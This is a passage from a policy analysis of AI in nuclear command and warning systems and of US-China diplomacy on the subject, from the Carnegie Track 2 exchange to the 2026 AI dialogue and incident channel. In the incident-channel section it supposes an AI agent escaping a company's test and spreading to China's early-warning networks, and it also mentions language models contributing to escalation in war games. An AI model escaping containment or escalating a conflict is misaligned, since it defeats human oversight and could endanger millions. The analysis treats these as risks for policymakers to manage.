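Lin considers limits on military AI "fundamentally unverifiable". As with hacking, inspectors would have to read the code that is actually running, and a determined government could disguise the code's purpose. He concludes that states should not rely on mutual agreements to give up AI in their nuclear forces.

*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, gives a more hopeful assessment. Much military AI has commercial origins, so its standards and tests are already partly public, and an agreement could refer to them more easily than to a classified programme. Militaries also absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement is less likely to be out of date within months. But a shared testing standard would not prove that the other side had followed it.

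New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the 2024 statement "low-hanging fruit", because leaders would hardly want to give a computer their most important power. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* says authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to do so. A pledge that covers only authorization therefore needs little verification, but it also changes little. Limiting AI in detection or assessment would change more, but a government that expected a military advantage from using AI there would be tempted to cheat.

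Lin recommends self-restraint for those steps. He considers an application less risky if mistakes do little harm, companies already use something similar, and people have time to review the output and can check it against known facts. The risk is also lower if the rest of the system can run without the AI and safeguards limit the damage when it fails. Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out meets most of these criteria. Software that judges in real time whether an attack has begun does badly on them because a mistake could be catastrophic, people have little time to review the output, and nobody can be certain of the answer before the missiles are due to land. A state can apply these criteria without waiting for its rival, as it can with the reviews of cyber operations that Levite and Perkovich recommend.

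### AI that improves warning

A general ban on AI in NC3 would also rule out some potentially useful applications. AI can process large volumes of data faster, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that this could give leaders more time to respond. It could also help officers resolve conflicting signals, which might have made Petrov's task easier. Lin thinks AI could also help guard the weapons by flagging worrying information about people with access to them.

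It is hard to know whether an AI warning system would work in a nuclear crisis, because such crises have been rare and developers have few real examples to train it on. Models have improved greatly since Su and colleagues made this point in October 2025, but the historical record has not grown much. They also cite war games in which language models contributed to escalation. Governments may not use the minutes they save for deliberation. If a faster system leads a military to conclude that launch on warning is now practical, the leader could have less time to decide than before.

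The 2021 paper is compatible with using AI selectively in NC3, since its authors ask for care but do not oppose such use in principle. A sensible test would be whether a given use leaves people with more time and more independent information. Extra sensors that officers can consult separately would meet this test, but a single score that replaces their judgment would not.

### AI that finds missiles

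AI that helps one country track another's mobile launchers and submarines may be a greater danger than automated launch, even if it has no connection to any nuclear command system. The country being tracked could no longer count on its ability to retaliate, and both sides would have more reason to strike first in a crisis.

The New York Times review of November 2026 suggests that Chinese military researchers take this seriously. Its reporter, Chris Buckley, read more than 100 recent Chinese studies and spoke to experts and former American officials. Stanciuc reports that the researchers fear AI will help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. China has about 620 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have around 1,800 deployed, so each warhead lost would matter more to China.

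These studies are evidence of what Chinese researchers fear American AI could do, but they do not establish that it can. China is also adapting. It has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts, test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine in July 2026, and is testing AI that could help its missiles evade defences. To disarm China, the United States would have to find and destroy nearly all of its missiles, which becomes harder as the arsenal grows and spreads out.

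That is a fair answer to the claim that AI will soon make a disarming strike possible. It is less reassuring about a crisis, because fear alone can change how a country prepares. Su and colleagues expect that a state worried about its ability to retaliate may adopt launch on warning, which would leave its leaders only minutes to judge an alarm. A pledge of human control would still be useful then, even with so little time to think.

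The ban on cyber intrusion does not address this problem, because it still permits intelligence from other sources, including satellite images that an AI could search for launchers. If the ban stopped American hackers from collecting information about the launchers, it might even make tracking them by satellite more attractive.

Perkovich and colleagues offer one idea that does not depend on the technology. The United States could acknowledge that it cannot escape its vulnerability to Chinese retaliation, and look for concrete ways to show that it will act accordingly. Its willingness to limit military competition would depend heavily on whether China refrained from changing borders by force. But Perkovich and colleagues doubt that even American acceptance of mutual destruction as the basis for stability would do much to reassure Beijing, where some regard the concept as aggressive.

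## The Carnegie exchange and the official China-US talks

The 2021 paper came out of four years of unofficial meetings. The Chinese and US governments began their own talks on AI in 2024. Those talks have so far produced one sentence about nuclear weapons and, in 2026, an agreement to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

### How the exchange worked

Carnegie and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies started their project in 2017 because they thought nuclear powers were neglecting cyber threats in their security talks. Working groups met in Washington in March 2017 and in Beijing in June 2017, October 2018 and November 2019. The two institutions also held seminars in Shanghai in January 2018 and in Beijing in March 2019, and more than ten online.

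The Chinese participants were closer to the state than the American ones. Perkovich and colleagues list fourteen Chinese experts they consulted. Lu Yin taught at the National Defense University of the People's Liberation Army, and Xu Weidi was a former senior fellow there. Two others worked at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear warheads. The university also helped found the Shanghai research centre that took part, and the centre says it serves "the highest levels of Chinese policymaking". The Carnegie team consulted two retired generals: Robert Schmidle, a former deputy commander of US Cyber Command, and John Davis, who had worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon.

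Academics who work for the Chinese military are unlikely to stray far from official policy when they talk to foreigners. Their participation suggests that Beijing was willing to allow discussion of the subject, and perhaps that it did not object to the idea of keeping hackers out of NC3. It is much weaker evidence that Beijing would sign an agreement to do so.

The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a grant-making foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment, paid for the project and the paper. The Shanghai institutes also had support from the China-United States Exchange Foundation, founded by Tung Chee-hwa, Hong Kong's first leader under Chinese rule.

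The group used only public sources, so it could not check its scenarios against real networks, but its members could have conversations that secrecy rules make difficult even within one government. Thomas Carothers, then Carnegie's interim president, writes in his foreword that high classification and divisions between institutions often hinder analysis. An officer who plans cyber operations may not be cleared to know how the nuclear forces communicate, and a nuclear officer may not be cleared to know about cyber operations. The authors hoped their paper would give officials on both sides shared unclassified knowledge to use in more discreet talks.

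Once the English draft was final, both teams translated, revised and proofread it word by word so that they could publish it in both languages. The wording matters because the usual Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe*, can also mean coercing an opponent, so a sentence that sounds defensive in English may sound like a threat in Chinese. The drawback of a text that both teams could sign is that it often sets American and Chinese opinions side by side without resolving the disagreement.

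Levite and Lu Chuanying, who led the Chinese team's research centre, worked together again on the 2022 volume about public cyber attribution, but no known joint work by Levite and Chinese experts is mainly about military AI.

### Trust first or steps first

Chinese officials, according to Perkovich and colleagues, believe that the two countries must build trust before they can resolve concrete disputes, while American officials believe that countries come to trust each other by resolving such disputes.

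Each government has reasons to prefer its own order. China has the smaller arsenal, and its experts consider it the weaker side in cyberspace, so it has more to lose if it reveals where its command systems are and the United States then breaks its word. American officials say China stopped keeping its 2015 pledge on intellectual property, so they want commitments they can check.

Each side also wants an admission from the other first. Washington insists that little can be done while China does not acknowledge that it has offensive cyber capabilities or say it is willing to discuss their use. Beijing wants Washington to acknowledge that American cyber capabilities are superior and that American strategy could threaten China's ability to retaliate. These admissions would end China's deniability and bring the United States close to accepting mutual vulnerability with China, which it has never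 done.

China took this approach in July 2024, when its foreign ministry suspended official arms control talks over US weapons sales to Taiwan. The two governments had revived the talks only eight months earlier. Beijing believed the sales had destroyed the political conditions for the talks, while Washington believed China had cut off discussion of nuclear risk when worsening relations made it most useful.

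Unofficial experts can avoid this problem because they can discuss a hypothetical intrusion without either side admitting to a real one. Carothers writes that the two teams found it easy to stay cooperative while relations between their governments worsened. But trust among twenty or so scholars does not transfer to two militaries, and most of the people who would have to keep out of each other's networks did not take part in the exchange.

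Reviews of a government's own cyber operations do not depend on the order, which may be why Levite and Perkovich emphasized them when writing without their Chinese co-authors.

### From Woodside to Lima

Official talks on AI began with a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. They agreed only that their governments would talk about the risks of advanced AI. A few days earlier, the South China Morning Post had reported that they were ready to pledge not to use AI in controlling nuclear warheads, but they made no such pledge.

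The governments held that conversation in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and China's foreign ministry led the Chinese one. American officials said beforehand that they did not expect specific results. In their summaries afterwards, the Americans mentioned concerns about China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained of American restrictions on China's AI industry. The delegations issued no joint statement, and neither government is known to have hosted a second round in this format.

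Biden and Xi met again in Lima in November 2024, four months after China suspended the arms control talks. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments included the nuclear weapons statement in their summaries of the meeting, but the leaders signed no agreement and set up no body to follow up on it.

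Washington and Beijing could agree on the Lima statement despite their dispute over sequence because it required little of either side. Washington could present it as a concrete step, and Beijing did not have to reveal or admit anything or change how its forces operate.

### Who prepared the Lima statement

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, has run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and security with Tsinghua University in Beijing since 2019. Brookings claims the dialogue laid the groundwork for Lima.

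The claim is plausible because the dialogue started four years before the governments agreed to discuss AI, and it gave Chinese experts a chance to learn what Americans meant by human control and explain it at home. The official talks can hardly have been the only preparation, since they consisted of a single unproductive day in Geneva.

But the main idea was already American policy, so Washington did not need scholars to suggest it. The United States, Britain and France had all adopted it in 2022. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to make the same commitment. The newspaper report before Woodside suggests that officials were considering something similar at least a year before Lima.

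It is harder to explain why Beijing agreed in November 2024 and not before. The Brookings dialogue might have made a difference here if its Chinese participants persuaded officials that the statement was harmless or useful. An account from one of those officials would be good evidence, as would an early draft that had passed through the dialogue, but neither is public. Brookings also has an interest in the claim that the dialogue mattered, because think tanks have to show their donors results. The dialogue probably helped, but nobody has shown that the leaders would have failed to agree without it.

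The case that the Carnegie exchange influenced the official talks is even weaker. No public evidence connects the exchange to the Lima statement or any other official outcome, and Levite and his co-authors were working on a different problem from the one the statement addressed. Neither government has publicly adopted any of the commitments they proposed.

The exchange may still have had effects that outsiders cannot see. Carothers writes that both teams consulted current and former government experts. If one of those experts later tightened the approval rules for certain operations at the Pentagon or the Central Military Commission, the change would be secret.

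### The talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry as saying that the first session took place in September, as part of the eighth round of trade talks. He called it the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism, so the new dialogue began in a different forum from the Geneva talks.

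Xi made a state visit to Washington later that month, and the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for the technology, while the Chinese version kept "AI". The White House said the next exchange would occur "by November", and the Chinese government said "in November".

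Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That phrase is broader than the Lima statement because it covers AI in general, but vaguer because it does not specify any decision that a human must make.

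Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called on the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle the technology. The Chinese foreign ministry's account says Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but it mentions no agreed safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes.

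Xi and Trump also agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". In the Chinese summary, "strategic stability" describes the relationship as a whole rather than having its nuclear meaning. The summary also covers trade, drugs and telecommunications fraud.

Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin addressed nuclear weapons in a separate declaration the same day. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. The leaders set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Still, China has long refused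 to join arms control negotiations with Russia and the United States because its arsenal is much smaller, so even a promise to talk with them about nuclear risk is a change.

It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the dialogue should discuss next, still described it on 24 November as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced by early December that it had happened. By contrast, China's Commerce Ministry quickly publicised the first meeting of the new Board of Trade, held by video on 13 November. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, explained the difference in priorities in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), saying that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or export controls on chips. Trump and Xi expect to meet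 again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### A channel for AI incidents

China and the United States agreed on an incident channel in the same month that AsiaOne reported on proposals from American and Chinese security experts, including a hotline for AI incidents and red lines for AI in nuclear systems. The agreement included something like the hotline but not the red lines. The timing does not prove that the experts influenced the agreement, since hotlines are a standard tool of diplomacy and the two governments had been preparing an AI dialogue since May.

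Bessent wants each side to use the channel to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The warning would therefore come from the country where the incident began, whereas Levite and his co-authors proposed that the victim send the notification.

The incident channel could improve on the 2021 proposal. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test at an American company, spreads through the internet and reaches a network that supports China's early-warning radars. Under the 2021 proposal, Chinese technicians would have to notice the agent, trace it to the United States and decide whether to call. With the incident channel, American officials could call first, perhaps before anyone in China had found the agent, and their explanation of what had happened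 would be more believable than a denial made after its discovery.

The channel would work only if the company told its own government in time and both governments considered such an event serious enough to report. China would also have to believe the call, even though a state that had sent the agent on purpose could use the same channel to claim it was an accident. EconoTimes reports that public statements do not specify who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

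A more detailed Chinese commentary, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, discusses what the November talks should cover. It was published by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. It suggests that the two sides first define which model behaviour counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control. They would then agree on which incidents a government has to report, how quickly, what information it must share and what happens if it doesn't report. The commentary cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to make progress on specific issues in November.

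This complicates the usual account that Washington wants concrete steps and Beijing wants trust. A state-linked Chinese source is asking for deadlines and penalties, while Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But a single commentary doesn't establish China's negotiating position, and this one does not mention military AI. The Chinese government may accept detailed rules more readily for commercial models, where American companies are ahead, than for its own nuclear forces.

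### How the two tracks compare

| | Carnegie exchange, 2017-2021 | Official talks, 2023-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Cyber threats to NC3, with AI in a few passages | Risks of advanced AI, plus human control over nuclear use |
| Participants | Scholars, retired American generals, Chinese military academics | Leaders and diplomats; trade and finance officials in 2026 |
| Specificity | Four commitments, with several versions of the main one | One sentence on nuclear use and an incident channel without published rules |
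| Binding force | None | Political pledges, but no treaty |
| Results | A paper in two languages, with no known official adoption | The Lima statement, a dialogue and an agreement to set up the channel |

The Carnegie group could be specific because nothing it wrote was binding. It could describe a promise that applied only in peacetime, or one that covered satellites but not ground stations, and leave the reader to choose. A government that writes down such a distinction reveals something about its plans and gives the other side a standard to hold it to. Officials therefore tend to start with statements that are already true of both countries.

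The choice of officials also limits what the current talks can achieve. Trade and finance officials know the AI companies and the chip controls, so they are reasonable people to lead talks on how to test commercial models. But they do not run warning centres or approve cyber operations, and neither defence ministry has a visible role in the dialogue. The participants in the Carnegie exchange knew the military questions well but had no authority to settle them.

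Neither the AI dialogue nor the promised nuclear-risk dialogue clearly covers AI in nuclear warning and command. The first is about advanced models in general, and the declaration that promises the second does not mention AI. Officials could add the subject to either agenda. The nuclear dialogue is the better choice because it would probably involve people who understand launch procedures. But it also includes Russia, and a Chinese official who is reluctant to describe China's warning system to the United States is unlikely to say more with Russia present too.
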